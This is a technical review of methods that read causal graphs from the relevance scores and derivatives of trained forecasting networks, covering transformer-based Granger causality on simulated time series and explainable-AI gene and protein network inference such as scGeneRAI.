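The simplification misses causes that affect only the spread of the target. If y has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e^{x/2}, then H is 0.5 but G is zero, because the best forecast is always zero. Wang and colleagues suggest training on richer likelihoods to catch such effects, but they use squared error in all their experiments. Muhammad and colleagues designed Mask2Cause to capture more than effects on the mean. It learns the graph together with the forecaster.

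### From derivatives to relevance

In the simulations, Wang and colleagues standardise each series and turn every past value into a token, with learned embeddings for its series and time step. They then compute LRP scores for each sample, using gradient × input with altered derivatives in the attention, normalisation and some other layers, and average the absolute values of the scores over the samples. Taking absolute values keeps the causes that lower their target, which CausalFormer's clipping can discard.

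They describe the average as a monotone proxy for gradient energy, meaning it should rank the inputs in the same order, but they don't prove this. The claim holds for a linear forecast of standardised, normally distributed series, where multiplying by the input scales every score by about 0.8. It can fail for a nonlinear forecast even if the derivatives are exact, as these calculated examples show.

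| Response of the forecast to the input | Gradient energy | Mean absolute gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 everywhere | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| Slope −1.5 everywhere | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Slope 1 everywhere | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Slope 2 within half a standard deviation of the mean, flat outside | 1.53 | 0.19 |

The last input has more gradient energy than the one above it but only a quarter of the relevance. Its slope is steep only where the input is close to zero, so multiplying by the input removes most of that slope. The average squared gradient would follow the theorem more closely and be no harder to compute. Wang and colleagues prefer LRP because they expect it to be less noisy than the raw gradient.

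### Good forecasts with the wrong derivatives

The theorem concerns the true conditional distribution, but the procedure differentiates a fitted network. A network can forecast accurately and still have inaccurate derivatives, as Higgs and colleagues found with the Lorenz system. The derivatives are least accurate when some inputs nearly determine others.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines the extreme case in which x₂ is always exactly half of x₁. The forecasts x₂ and 1.5x₂ − 0.25x₁ then agree on all possible data, but their derivatives with respect to x₁ are 0 and −0.25. In the paper's tests on a pair of models like this, four gradient-based methods each gave x₁ a score of zero under one model and a clearly positive score under the other. When x₂ also had its own noise, the same methods correctly distinguished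 a model that used x₁ directly from one that did not.

The three methods that replace an input with a value that is plausible given the other inputs avoided the false arrow, but they were not sensitive enough. When the model did use x₁, two of them still gave it a score of zero, and the third gave it 0.01.

Wang and colleagues exclude exact ties between inputs by assuming that the inputs have a density on a box-shaped region, which lets each input vary while the others stay fixed. The Lorenz 96 equations contain no noise, so past states determine later ones and the theorem does not cover data simulated from them. Measured series can also be nearly tied. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (Lade, Jasti and colleagues, 2026) mentions two climate indices, ENSO and SOI, that record the same physical signal with opposite signs. A network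 could forecast equally well from either index or from any mixture of the two, so its derivatives would depend more on how it was trained than on the climate.

### Choosing the cut-off

In a trained network practically no derivative is exactly zero, so the theorem's "above zero" criterion would draw nearly every possible arrow. Wang and colleagues propose two rules for binarization. The top-k rule draws arrows from the k past values with the highest relevance for each target. The uniform-threshold rule divides the relevances for a target by their sum and keeps every past value whose share exceeds 1/(L × p), the share each value would get if all were equally relevant. Here L is the window length and p is the number of series.

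The threshold rule worked about as well as top-k in small problems but drew too many false arrows as the window grew. This may be because longer windows contain more false candidates that could pass the cut-off. With 10 series and 5 lags, there are 50 candidates and the cut-off is 2%. If three real causes take 70% of the relevance, the other 47 candidates average 0.64%, so a false candidate gets an arrow only if its relevance is about three times that average. With 50 lags, the multiple is about the same, but there are about ten times as many false candidates. Wang and colleagues add that relevance varies unevenly across lags in long windows. They also found that the transformer tends to give the most recent time step too much relevance.

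Top-k avoids this by fixing the number of arrows in advance, so it draws k arrows even to a series that has no causes.

### Simulated systems

Wang and colleagues tested their method on data from a simulator that lets researchers break one assumption at a time. Lawrence, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) presented the simulator in *Data Generating Process to Evaluate Causal Discovery Techniques for Time Series Data*. The basic system has 10 variables, lags of up to 5 steps and linear effects. Variants have up to 50 variables (100 in the detailed results) and lags of up to 50 steps. The series have 50,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 time steps, far more than the 1,000 in the Lorenz 96 series of the CausalFormer experiments.

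The table gives F1 for the transformer and three established methods. VAR-LiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. DYNOTEARS fits a sparse linear graph by continuous optimisation. PCMCI runs a series of conditional independence tests, which here use partial correlation, a linear measure. The regimes in the last two rows are stretches of time with different causal graphs.

| Test | Transformer | VAR-LiNGAM | DYNOTEARS | PCMCI |
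|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Linear, 50 variables | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Nonlinear, 50 variables | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Linear, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Sums of sigmoids | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Neural network, noise added | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Neural network, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
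| 2 linear regimes, 1,000,000 steps | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 10 linear regimes, 1,000,000 steps | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The transformer is the most consistent of the four methods. It has no advantage on linear systems with short lags, although Wang and colleagues write that it consistently beats the other methods in high dimensions. Its lead is clearest with many nonlinear variables or a few regimes. It also improves with more data. With two linear regimes, its F1 rises from 0.62 at 50,000 steps to 0.79 at 1,000,000, but with ten regimes it reaches only 0.25 at 1,000,000. Accuracy improves faster with data when successive regimes differ in only a few arrows, which is probably more realistic.

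The results for nonlinear systems with long lags look unreliable. The transformer's F1 is about 0.95, far above its other nonlinear scores. With few exceptions, the results for five competing methods also match their results on the linear systems to the last digit. Either the nonlinear data were nearly linear or someone copied the wrong numbers.

The F1 score also depends on k, the number of causes selected for each variable. The simulator gives each variable three direct causes on average, and the reported errors match k = 3, which produces 30 arrows for ten variables. The basic linear system had 27.3 real arrows on average. The transformer found all of them, and its other 2.7 arrows were wrong, so its F1 of 0.95 is the highest possible with k = 3. Even with a perfect ranking, F1 could be at most 0.54 with k = 1 and 0.71 with k = 5.

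The competing methods had no such help and mostly ran with default settings. PCMCI also found every real arrow in the basic system but added 25 false ones. Keeping only its three strongest arrows per target would have made the comparison fairer and might have removed many of the false ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried selecting the strongest arrows across the whole graph, which lets targets have different numbers of causes. To make scores comparable between targets, they ranked the candidates for each target within every sample and averaged the ranks. Real arrows ranked higher, and their ranks varied less between samples. In small systems with five variables and two lags, this method gave more accurate graphs than a fixed number of arrows per target, but the user still has to choose the total number of arrows.

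### Hidden variables and instantaneous effects

Wang and colleagues report that the transformer learns spurious links as the number of hidden variables grows. F1 does fall steadily, but the fixed k alone could cause this. The numbers of real arrows below are calculated from the reported error counts.

| Hidden variables | Real arrows | Arrows drawn | Recall | Transformer F1 | DYNOTEARS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
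| 0 | 27.3 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

As more variables are hidden, fewer of the real arrows run between observed ones. The transformer finds all of these arrows in every test, but the procedure still draws 30, so when only 13.3 are real, at least 16.7 must be wrong. These scores therefore can't show whether hidden variables gave non-causes high relevance. They probably did to some extent, because PCMCI, which can draw any number of arrows, drew 25 false ones with no hidden variables and 53 with ten. A ranking measure such as AUROC would have tested this directly.

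To remedy this, Wang and colleagues pass the graph to L-PCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden common causes, and let it consider only the transformer's arrows. This gave much more accurate graphs than the transformer alone and avoids most of L-PCMCI's computationally heavy search. It works only if the transformer's graph misses very few arrows, since L-PCMCI can't restore them. Recall was perfect in these linear tests but only between 0.42 and 0.77 in the tests with various nonlinear functions.

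Instantaneous effects cause similar errors, because a variable's current value is missing from the window and acts like a hidden influence on the other variables. The remedy is to add every possible instantaneous arrow to the transformer's graph, then use PCMCI+ or DYNOTEARS, which can handle such effects, to remove the arrows that the data do not support. This also improved the graphs. In both cases, however, the final graph comes from a conventional causal discovery method and depends on that method's assumptions.

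### Comparing relevance with interventions and attention

To check the relevance scores, Wang and colleagues raised each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the forecast. The changes correlated strongly with relevance, more so on linear data than on nonlinear data. A strong correlation is almost guaranteed when the network has learned a linear function, because both quantities are then proportional to the size of the coefficient. The intervention changes the network's inputs but not the simulated system, so it tests how the forecast depends on those inputs. *Causal-INSIGHT* skips relevance and builds its graph from such interventions, by clamping the inputs of a fixed, trained forecaster.

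Attention weights were a poor substitute for relevance in a four-layer transformer. In a one-layer transformer, they gave much more accurate graphs, which also agreed better with LRP. In the upper layers of a deeper network, each token already mixes information from several series. CausalFormer mostly avoids this problem because it has only one attention layer. With LRP, however, the four-layer network recovered nonlinear and long-range graphs more accurately than the one-layer network did.

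Huang and colleagues avoid altered derivatives by slightly changing the inputs, and their relative threshold lets the number of arrows vary between targets. But as they describe it, they average the changes in the forecast before taking absolute values, so effects that change sign can cancel. For example, if the target is the product of two independent series that both average zero, the derivative with respect to one series is the current value of the other. That derivative also averages zero, so both causes can go undetected. Gradient energy would detect both because it squares the derivative before averaging.

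The method also lets users forbid an arrow they know to be wrong and retrain the network without it. It gives each series separate tokens for its roles as a possible cause and as a target, to keep forbidden information from reaching the target through a third series. But as printed, the mask multiplies the attention scores before the softmax, as CausalFormer's does, so a forbidden series would still get some weight. Setting its score to minus infinity would reduce that weight to zero.

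### A pretrained forecaster

If forecasting networks learn causal structure as a by-product, a network already trained on many kinds of series might yield the causal graph of a new system without further training. Wang and colleagues tried this with Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon. Chronos-2 cuts each series into patches of consecutive values and alternates between attention over time and attention across related series, as described in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

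Wang and colleagues used three linear datasets and had Chronos-2 forecast the next 16 time steps from the previous 320. The forecasts were good but not perfect, and the causal graphs were worse. Chronos-2 has no built-in way to tell variables apart, and giving each variable its own embedding improved the graphs, even when the embeddings were random. Fine-tuning the embeddings and the normalisation layers helped further. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models are noisy discoverers that may not be ready for practical use, and they attribute this to time series being more varied and noisier than text.

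Forecasting in patches also conflicts with the theorem. When the network predicts the tenth step of a patch, a cause three steps earlier lies inside the same patch, so the input window does not contain it. The network has to rely on earlier values that predict the missing one, and these may well be indirect causes.

### CausalTime and the two-layer network

Wang and colleagues also used *CausalTime* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with air-quality, traffic and medical data. Its series are simulated, although Wang and colleagues present it as a real-world test. To build it, Cheng and colleagues first fit a neural network to real measurements. They then choose a graph, either from prior knowledge, such as the distance between measuring stations, or by keeping the inputs with the highest importance scores in the fitted network. Finally, they generate new series whose true graph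 they know by construction. Cheng and colleagues stress that choosing the graph is not causal discovery and need not uncover the real causes. Where they used importance scores, the benchmark may favour methods that look for the inputs most important to a neural network's predictions.

The strongest competitor on air quality and traffic by AUROC is JRNGC-F, by Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*. It also reads the graph from a forecaster's derivatives. Methods such as cMLP need a separate network for each target, because the first-layer weights of a shared network can't show which series affects which target. Zhou and colleagues instead train one network for all targets and use its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every forecast with respect to every past value. During training they minimise

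$$\text{squared forecasting error} + \lambda\,\lVert J\rVert_F^2$$

where the last term is the sum of all the squared derivatives, so a derivative stays large only if it helps the forecast enough. Computing every derivative at every step would be slow. They therefore combine the forecasts with random weights and differentiate the combination, which estimates the sum in a single pass.

For CausalTime, Wang and colleagues simplified their transformer to one layer and one attention head, replaced the separate tokens with vectors and added a penalty that makes the gradients sparse. This version is therefore closer to JRNGC-F than to the plain transformer in the simulations. They also tested a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic feed-forward network. AUPRC in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

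| Dataset | Measure | Transformer | Two-layer MLP | JRNGC-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Air quality | AUPRC | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Traffic | AUROC | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Traffic | AUPRC | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Medical | AUROC | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Medical | AUPRC | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

JRNGC-F beats the transformer on all six measures. Wang and colleagues' claim that their transformer ranks among the top three on air quality and traffic is true only for AUROC, and on air quality only if one excludes their MLP. By AUPRC, the transformer ranks tenth of sixteen methods on air quality and sixth on traffic.

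The MLP beats the transformer on the air quality data and, by a wide margin, on the medical data, where it has the best scores of all the methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to small networks needing less data. A convolutional network also does about as well as their deep transformer in many of the simulations. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which applies to any model that estimates the conditional distribution well enough. Whatever causal information the derivatives carry is therefore not specific to transformers, although the paper's title implies that it is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model is flexible and say they emphasise transformers for their potential at larger scales.

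### Does the architecture matter?

Lade and colleagues started with a similar idea but later rejected it. They had noticed that Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, seemed to reveal Granger causality after training only on next-step forecasts. They read the graph from the product of Mamba's input and output weights. But when they compared five architectures of matched size on six simulated datasets, a purely linear network did as well as Mamba or better on every one. On a three-variable Lorenz system, the linear network's AUROC was 0.94 and Mamba's was 0.52.

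Conventional methods did better still on Lorenz 96 with F = 10. PCMCI had an AUROC of 0.99, a simple Granger test had 0.98, and Lasso, a sparse linear regression, had 0.97, while Mamba had 0.72. These results don't refute Wang and colleagues, because a gradient would include everything between Mamba's input and output layers, which the product of the weights ignores. But in a linear network that product is the matrix of derivatives, so the product's good results on the simpler systems are also results for gradients.

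The theorem assumes that a network has already learned the right distribution, so any argument for transformers in particular would have to be based on how they learn. In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) find that when the causal inputs are strongly correlated, gradient descent filters out the spurious ones and the network comes to rely almost entirely on the causes. Their theoretical analysis covers a simplified transformer and a minimal causal chain, and it is not yet clear whether the effect also occurs when forecasting many series at once.

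## Gene networks from static single-cell data

The forecasting networks could rely on time order, because causes come before their effects in the data. Biologists usually have no such order when they infer a gene regulatory network, a graph of which genes raise or lower the expression of which others. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures expression by counting the RNA molecules from each gene in a cell, but it destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell twice.

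*Single-cell gene regulatory network prediction by explainable AI* (Keyl, Bischoff and colleagues, 2023) introduced scGeneRAI, a method for static single-cell data. According to *Interpretable deep learning in single-cell omics* (Wagle, Long and colleagues, 2024), a neural network predicts a gene's expression from a set of other genes, and LRP scores those genes. Most methods produce one average network for a whole population of cells, but scGeneRAI produces one for each cell. This is attractive in cancer research, because a small group of unusual cells can survive a treatment that kills the rest.

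The same group had already used this approach on proteins in *Patient-level proteomic network prediction by explainable artificial intelligence* (Keyl, Bockmayr and colleagues, 2022), where they drew a separate network for each patient's tumour. They assume that if a neural network can reliably predict one protein from others, regulatory relationships exist between them. Their procedure shows what such a score contains and where this assumption can fail.

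### Filling in hidden proteins

In each training sample, the network predicts the levels of a randomly hidden selection of proteins from the visible ones. The probability of hiding a protein also varies at random, from 1% to 99%, so one network learns to predict any protein from almost any selection of the others. In cross-validation, its mean squared error was 0.48 on levels scaled to unit variance, so it explained roughly half of the variation.

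Scaling also sets each protein's average level to zero, so zero can't be used to mark a hidden protein. Keyl and colleagues therefore give the network two inputs per protein, x and 1 − x, and set both to zero if the protein is hidden. A protein at its average level enters as (0, 1) and a hidden one as (0, 0).

This encoding makes LRP's implicit all-zero baseline sensible, because all zeros means that every protein is hidden. The training data included nearly empty samples, so the baseline is not far from what the network was trained on. When every protein is hidden, the best prediction for any target is its average level, which is zero. The scores therefore explain why the network predicts a level above or below the average.

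### From one prediction to one network per tumour

To explain a target protein, the method hides it, hides each of the other proteins with probability one half, and has the network predict the target. Relevance starts at the predicted value, as in standard LRP, so a prediction close to zero doesn't inflate the scores, unlike in CausalFormer.

They use a gamma rule adapted to negative numbers, which gives more weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. They set γ to 0.01, which had worked best in their earlier experiments. At this value, the adaptation makes little difference, and the scores are close to gradient × input on the doubled inputs. A protein's relevance for the target is the sum of the scores of its two inputs.

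They repeat this 100 times for each target protein, with a different random selection of visible proteins each time, and average the scores. With 147 proteins, each tumour requires 14,700 predictions.

Randomly hiding proteins helps when some are redundant. If two visible proteins carry the same information, the network may rely on only one of them, but it has to use the other when that one is hidden. However, indirect relationships also receive relevance. Suppose A affects C only through B, in a linear chain where neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. A adds nothing to the prediction of C when B is visible, but when B is hidden, A becomes the best available predictor, with a coefficient of 0.64. Averaged over all the selections, A's relevance for C is 40% of B's.

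In the last step, they merge the two scores for each pair:

$$S_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|R_{A\to B}| + |R_{B\to A}|\big)$$

where R_{A→B} is the relevance of A for the prediction of B. The result is an undirected, unsigned network with a continuous score for each of the 10,731 pairs. They don't binarize it, since interactions between proteins range from very weak to strong.

### What merging discards

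Taking the absolute values of relevance scores keeps proteins that lower their target and prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling when averaged over patients. This discards the sign, but the sign does not reliably show whether a protein raises or lowers its target, because it can change with the input level even when the regulation stays the same.

The sign of the derivative is a better guide to whether one gene activates or inhibits another. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a separate network for each gene and use its gradients. A positive derivative suggests activation and a negative one inhibition, and each edge takes the sign found in most cells. They also score the two directions between a pair of genes separately.

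The loss of direction is more serious, though it barely lowers some performance measures. For example, a network of 100 genes might have 200 real arrows among the 9,900 possible ones, with no two genes regulating each other. A symmetric score that ranks every linked pair above every unlinked one would have an AUROC of 0.99, even though half of its top 400 arrows would be wrong because it scores each real arrow the same as its reverse. The merged score also can't distinguish a feedback loop, in which two genes regulate each other, from regulation in one direction.

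### Why the larger score need not point the right way

Keeping both scores would preserve more information, and Keyl and colleagues suggest that future studies with larger datasets should test whether the pair gives any indication of causal direction. In general, the pair can't determine the direction, because the expression levels of a regulator and its target can each help predict the other.

The simplest case has two genes, A and B, one of which regulates the other. Their expression levels are scaled to unit variance and have a correlation of 0.8. B equals 0.8A plus noise if A regulates B, and A equals 0.8B plus noise if B regulates A. With normally distributed noise, both systems produce data with the same distribution, so no analysis of those data can tell them apart, however many cells it includes.

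With more genes, the two scores usually differ, but the difference may reflect the number of regulators and targets rather than the direction. The table gives the coefficients of the best linear predictions from all other genes in three made-up systems. Each target is the sum of its regulators plus noise with the same variance as one regulator, and every gene is then scaled to unit variance.

| System | Regulator's coefficient when predicting a target | Target's coefficient when predicting a regulator |
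|---|---|---|
| One regulator, one target | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One regulator, three targets | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Three regulators, one target | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When one gene regulates three others (second row), the regulator has the larger coefficient because the three targets each contribute only part of the prediction of the regulator. When three genes regulate one (third row), the target has the larger coefficient. Always drawing the arrow from the gene with the larger coefficient would therefore be correct throughout the first case but reverse every arrow in the other.

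*FlowGRN* (Tong and Pang, 2026) makes the same criticism of snapshot methods in general, arguing that they cannot identify the direction of regulation because they discard time. The criticism applies to GENIE3, a widely used method that predicts each gene from the others with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and treats the importance scores as regulatory strength. GENIE3 gives each pair of genes two scores, one for each direction, but by the same argument these scores cannot identify which gene regulates the other.

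The direction of each arrow has to come from other information. A biologist can allow arrows only from transcription factors, which are proteins that bind DNA and control other genes. Time order also helps, as it did for the forecasting transformer, and so do experiments that change one gene directly, like those that produced the perturbed cells in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026). Some statistical methods infer direction from assumptions such as non-Gaussian noise.

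Tong and Pang try to recover the missing time order. They learn how cells could have moved from one snapshot to the next, simulate continuous trajectories, and analyse those with a version of GENIE3 for time series. They tried inferring the network from the gradients of the learned motion, but found this inaccurate because of indirect regulation. The arrows in the final network still depend on the reconstructed trajectories, which nobody observed.

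### A stronger edge or a higher level

LRP scores depend on the level of the input, which causes a problem for networks of single patients or cells but not for average networks.

Suppose that in a linear model with the doubled inputs, protein A contributes 0.3x − 0.1(1 − x), or 0.4x − 0.1, to the prediction of B, where x is A's level in standard deviations from average. One more unit of A always adds 0.4 to the prediction. But A's relevance for B is 0.7 in a patient whose level of A is two standard deviations above average, and zero in a patient whose level is a quarter of a standard deviation above average. The two patients' networks therefore differ in this edge, even though the same model applies to both.

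A nonlinear network can also learn real differences in regulation, for instance that A matters for B only when a third protein is present. The relevance score mixes these differences with variation in the input's level. Comparing derivatives between patients would remove the direct effect of the input's level, at least for a linear model.

Single-cell data make this worse because of dropouts, genes that a cell expresses but the sequencing doesn't detect. A dropout enters the data as an ordinary zero, so a prediction network treats it as a low measurement. Thousands of other cells dilute this error in an average network, but in a network for one cell, a single dropout can change every edge of the affected gene. Filling in the zeros beforehand to correct for dropouts adds false edges to the inferred networks, as Tong and Pang note.

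### Tests on simulated proteins

Keyl and colleagues tested the protein method on data from a simulator with 32 artificial proteins in four groups of eight. The simulator is itself a neural network, with connections only between proteins that are supposed to interact. To produce one sample, it starts with all levels at zero, then adds noise and updates the levels 50 times. The noise is correlated between proteins to imitate the influence of unmeasured proteins.

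In the first dataset, all four groups were active in every sample. In the second, only one group was active in each sample, so the method had to find the right network for each sample. Each dataset had 2,000 samples for training and 2,000 for testing. For single samples, the method was compared with LIONESS using ordinary correlations. LIONESS builds an average network with and without one sample and estimates that sample's network from the difference. The table gives AUROC.

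| Test | LRP | GENIE3 | LIONESS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network in every sample | 0.996 | 0.988 | – | 0.755 |
| Different networks, all pairs | 0.934 | – | 0.893 | – |
| Different networks, only pairs that interact in some samples | 0.956 | – | 0.739 | – |

LRP and GENIE3 both handle the correlated noise much better than plain correlation does, and the gap between them is small. LRP's clearest advantage is on the edges that vary between samples, shown in the last row.

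However, this task is easier than finding a regulatory network. The true graph connects all members of a group to each other, so a method could get a perfect score by sorting the proteins into the four groups. Indirect edges within a group are never errors, and methods don't need to infer direction because the true graph is undirected.

The results for single samples may also depend partly on the protein levels themselves. A protein with no interactions in a given sample receives no input from the others, so its level probably differs from that of an interacting protein. A score that depends on the level could reflect this difference. Ranking pairs by how far both proteins are from their average levels would be a useful baseline.

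### Proteins in 5,114 tumours

For real data, Keyl and colleagues used protein measurements from 5,114 tumours, training on half of them and drawing networks for the other half. They ranked protein pairs by their median score across patients and compared the top 100 with Reactome, a database of known molecular interactions. Reactome contained 56 of these pairs, against 42 of GENIE3's top 100. It would contain about 17 of 100 random pairs, because the researchers kept only proteins with at least four known neighbours, which left 1,838 known interactions among the 10,731 pairs.

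That is good evidence that the strongest scores link biologically related proteins, but some of the matches may be trivial. The dataset includes both ordinary proteins and their phosphorylated forms, which carry an added phosphate group, and the researchers counted each such pair as a known interaction. These pairs also had the highest scores, with a median of 0.47 compared with 0.28 for all others. GENIE3's top 100 also benefited from these pairs, so they affect the absolute number of matches more than the comparison between the methods.

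Two of the strongest edges illustrate the problem with inferring regulation from prediction, since a shared regulator can produce a high score without a direct link between two proteins. NF-κB and tuberin had a median score of 0.98, and the paper supports this edge with the finding that a third protein, GSK3, phosphorylates both. Fibronectin and PAI-1 scored 0.78, but TGF-β regulates both, and the paper says their interaction may be indirect.

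When Keyl and colleagues arranged the individual networks by similarity, many tumours of the same type fell into the same cluster. One cluster contained tumours of different types and had strong edges among six proteins, including c-MET, PARP and Caspase-8. Earlier work had reported a similar pattern in lung cancer. The scores of these edges were correlated across patients, with coefficients between 0.7 and 0.99, which the researchers interpret as a possible common regulatory mechanism. The correlations could also arise if all six proteins had unusual levels in the same patients. The researchers say the interactions still need experimental validation.

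### scGeneRAI on lung cancer and blood cells

Keyl and colleagues tested scGeneRAI on synthetic data, then applied it to cells from a cohort of human lung cancers. The networks showed characteristic patterns for tumour cells and normal epithelial cells, which line the airways. Some subnetworks appeared only in the tumour cells of certain patients, or in subgroups of those cells.

These findings describe the inferred networks. Tumour and normal cells differ in their expression levels, so their LRP scores would likely differ even if their regulation were the same. Confirming that a patient's tumour has its own regulatory subnetwork would require experiments on that patient's cells.

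Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), who developed a competing method, provide an outside comparison in *ScReNI*. They selected 400 blood cells, 50 from each of eight known types, and ran each method with its default settings on the 500 genes that varied most. They then kept the 500 strongest edges in each cell's network, counted each gene's outgoing edges and clustered the cells by these counts. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the known cell types, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

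| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| ScReNI, expression and chromatin data | 0.867 |
| ScReNI, expression only | 0.744 |
| CeSpGRN | 0.727 |
| CSN | 0.609 |
| scGeneRAI | 0.182 |
| LIONESS | 0.003 |

scGeneRAI does poorly here, and the extra chromatin data, which show which stretches of DNA are accessible, don't explain it, since three methods without such data score far higher. But the test favours methods that pool similar cells. ScReNI builds each cell's network from that cell and its nearest neighbours, and CeSpGRN gives similar cells more weight. Cells of the same type then share much of their data, so their networks resemble each other almost by construction. CSN, which tests for statistical dependence between pairs of genes, is a more awkward comparison for scGeneRAI because Xu and colleagues do not describe any such pooling for it.

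Good clusters also don't require correct edges. A more direct test checked predicted links between 21 transcription factors and 348 target genes against ChIP-seq experiments, which locate where a transcription factor binds DNA. ScReNI with chromatin data had higher precision and recall than scGeneRAI and the other methods for the 50 and 80 strongest links. It has an advantage in this test because it uses likely binding sites as an input. Binding gives each edge a direction, from the transcription factor to the gene, but it doesn't prove that the gene's expression changes.

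A related test on mouse retinal cells did not include scGeneRAI. The best method tested had a precision of only 0.047, so fewer than one in twenty of its predicted links matched a known binding site.

scGeneRAI has received little attention as a competitor in other recent work. Tong and colleagues cite it but do not include it among the eleven methods they compare with their own on BEELINE, a standard benchmark for gene networks. Tong and Pang list LRP among the newer deep-learning approaches and say that many of these have not yet matched tree ensembles such as GENIE3 in accuracy or the number of genes they can handle.

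## Relevance scores tested against a known gene network

Nobody has a complete list of which genes regulate which in a real cell, so researchers can check the networks that scGeneRAI produces only against partial evidence, such as known binding sites. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2026) use simulated cells, so they know the whole graph that generated the data. They train a large neural network to predict how the cells respond when an experimenter raises or lowers one gene's activity, compute LRP scores for its predictions, and compare the scores with the graph. They mainly want to find out what the neural network has learned, and they warn against treating the scores as discoveries about regulation.

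### The simulated cells

Each simulated cell has 128 genes. Their expression levels x change over time according to

$$d\mathbf{x} = (A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\gamma})\,dt + \sigma\,d\mathbf{w}$$

Entry A_ji of the matrix A is the effect of gene i on gene j. The vector b sets the baseline levels, and the last term adds random noise. The perturbation γ is a constant push on one gene, so its other entries are zero. The simulator picks ten regulators at random for each gene and gives each arrow a random sign and a strength between 1 and 3. About 8% of the possible arrows are therefore real, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.08.

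The network receives simulated RNA counts, which scatter around the true levels, rather than x itself. The counts are first rescaled and log-transformed in the usual way. The simulator also has two contexts, which stand in for two cell types. The second replaces half of each gene's regulators and changes the baselines.

The dataset for the perturbation task has five million control cells and one million perturbed cells, with every gene perturbed in some of them. No perturbed cell has a matching control cell, as in real experiments, where sequencing destroys the cell.

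### Direct and total effects

A push on one gene changes its direct targets, which then change their own targets. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore compare the scores with two different vectors:

$$\mathbf{d} = A\boldsymbol{\gamma} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{t} = -A^{-1}\boldsymbol{\gamma}$$

The direct effects d are the pushed gene's column of A, multiplied by the strength of the push. Only the gene's direct targets have nonzero entries, apart from the pushed gene itself, which the scoring leaves out. The total effects t are the changes in average levels once the cell has settled. At that point the push and the regulation balance, so At + γ = 0, which gives the formula.

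A made-up chain of three genes shows the difference. Gene 1 raises gene 2 with strength 1.5, gene 2 lowers gene 3 with strength 2, and all three levels decay towards their baselines at the same rate. The table gives the effects of pushing gene 1 by 10.

| Gene | Direct effect | Total effect, decay rate 1 | Total effect, decay rate 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pushed) | not scored | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 0.15 |
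| 3 | 0 | −30 | −0.03 |

Biologists usually measure differential expression, the difference in average expression between perturbed and control cells, which reflects total effects. With slow decay, gene 3 responds twice as strongly as gene 2, although gene 1 doesn't regulate gene 3 directly. With fast decay, the disturbance fades along the chain and the direct target responds most.

A direct target can also fail to respond. If gene 1 raised gene 3 directly with strength 3, as well as acting through gene 2, then at a decay rate of 1 the direct route would add 30 and the route through gene 2 would subtract 30, leaving gene 3 unchanged.

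The simulated network is probably closer to the last column. With ten regulators per gene at these strengths, the levels would grow without limit unless the decay rate exceeded roughly 6 or 7, based on a standard estimate for random matrices. Differential expression should therefore be a fairly good guide to direct arrows in this simulator, but it may be worse in real cells.

Comparing several perturbations can separate direct from total effects. In the chain with a decay rate of 1, a push of 1 on gene 2 lowers gene 3 by 2. Gene 2's rise of 15 therefore accounts for gene 3's entire fall of 30, so no direct arrow from gene 1 is needed to explain it. Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose model is one basis of the simulator, prove in *Latent Causal Diffusions for Single-Cell Perturbation Modeling* that sufficiently varied perturbations of a linear system determine every direct effect. They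 tested this on simulated linear systems without measurement noise, by training a network on the data and computing the direct effects from its responses. When they perturbed every gene, the median AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 for networks with randomly placed arrows and between 0.74 and 0.84 for networks with a few dominant regulators. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also perturb every gene, but they score each perturbation separately, without comparing experiments in this way.

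### A network that predicts perturbed cells

The first of the neural network's two parts is scGPT, a transformer that represents each gene by a token combining its identity and its expression level. Researchers normally use a version pretrained on millions of real cells, but here it is trained from scratch on eight million simulated control cells. It learns to predict the levels of hidden genes from the visible ones, much as in scGeneRAI.

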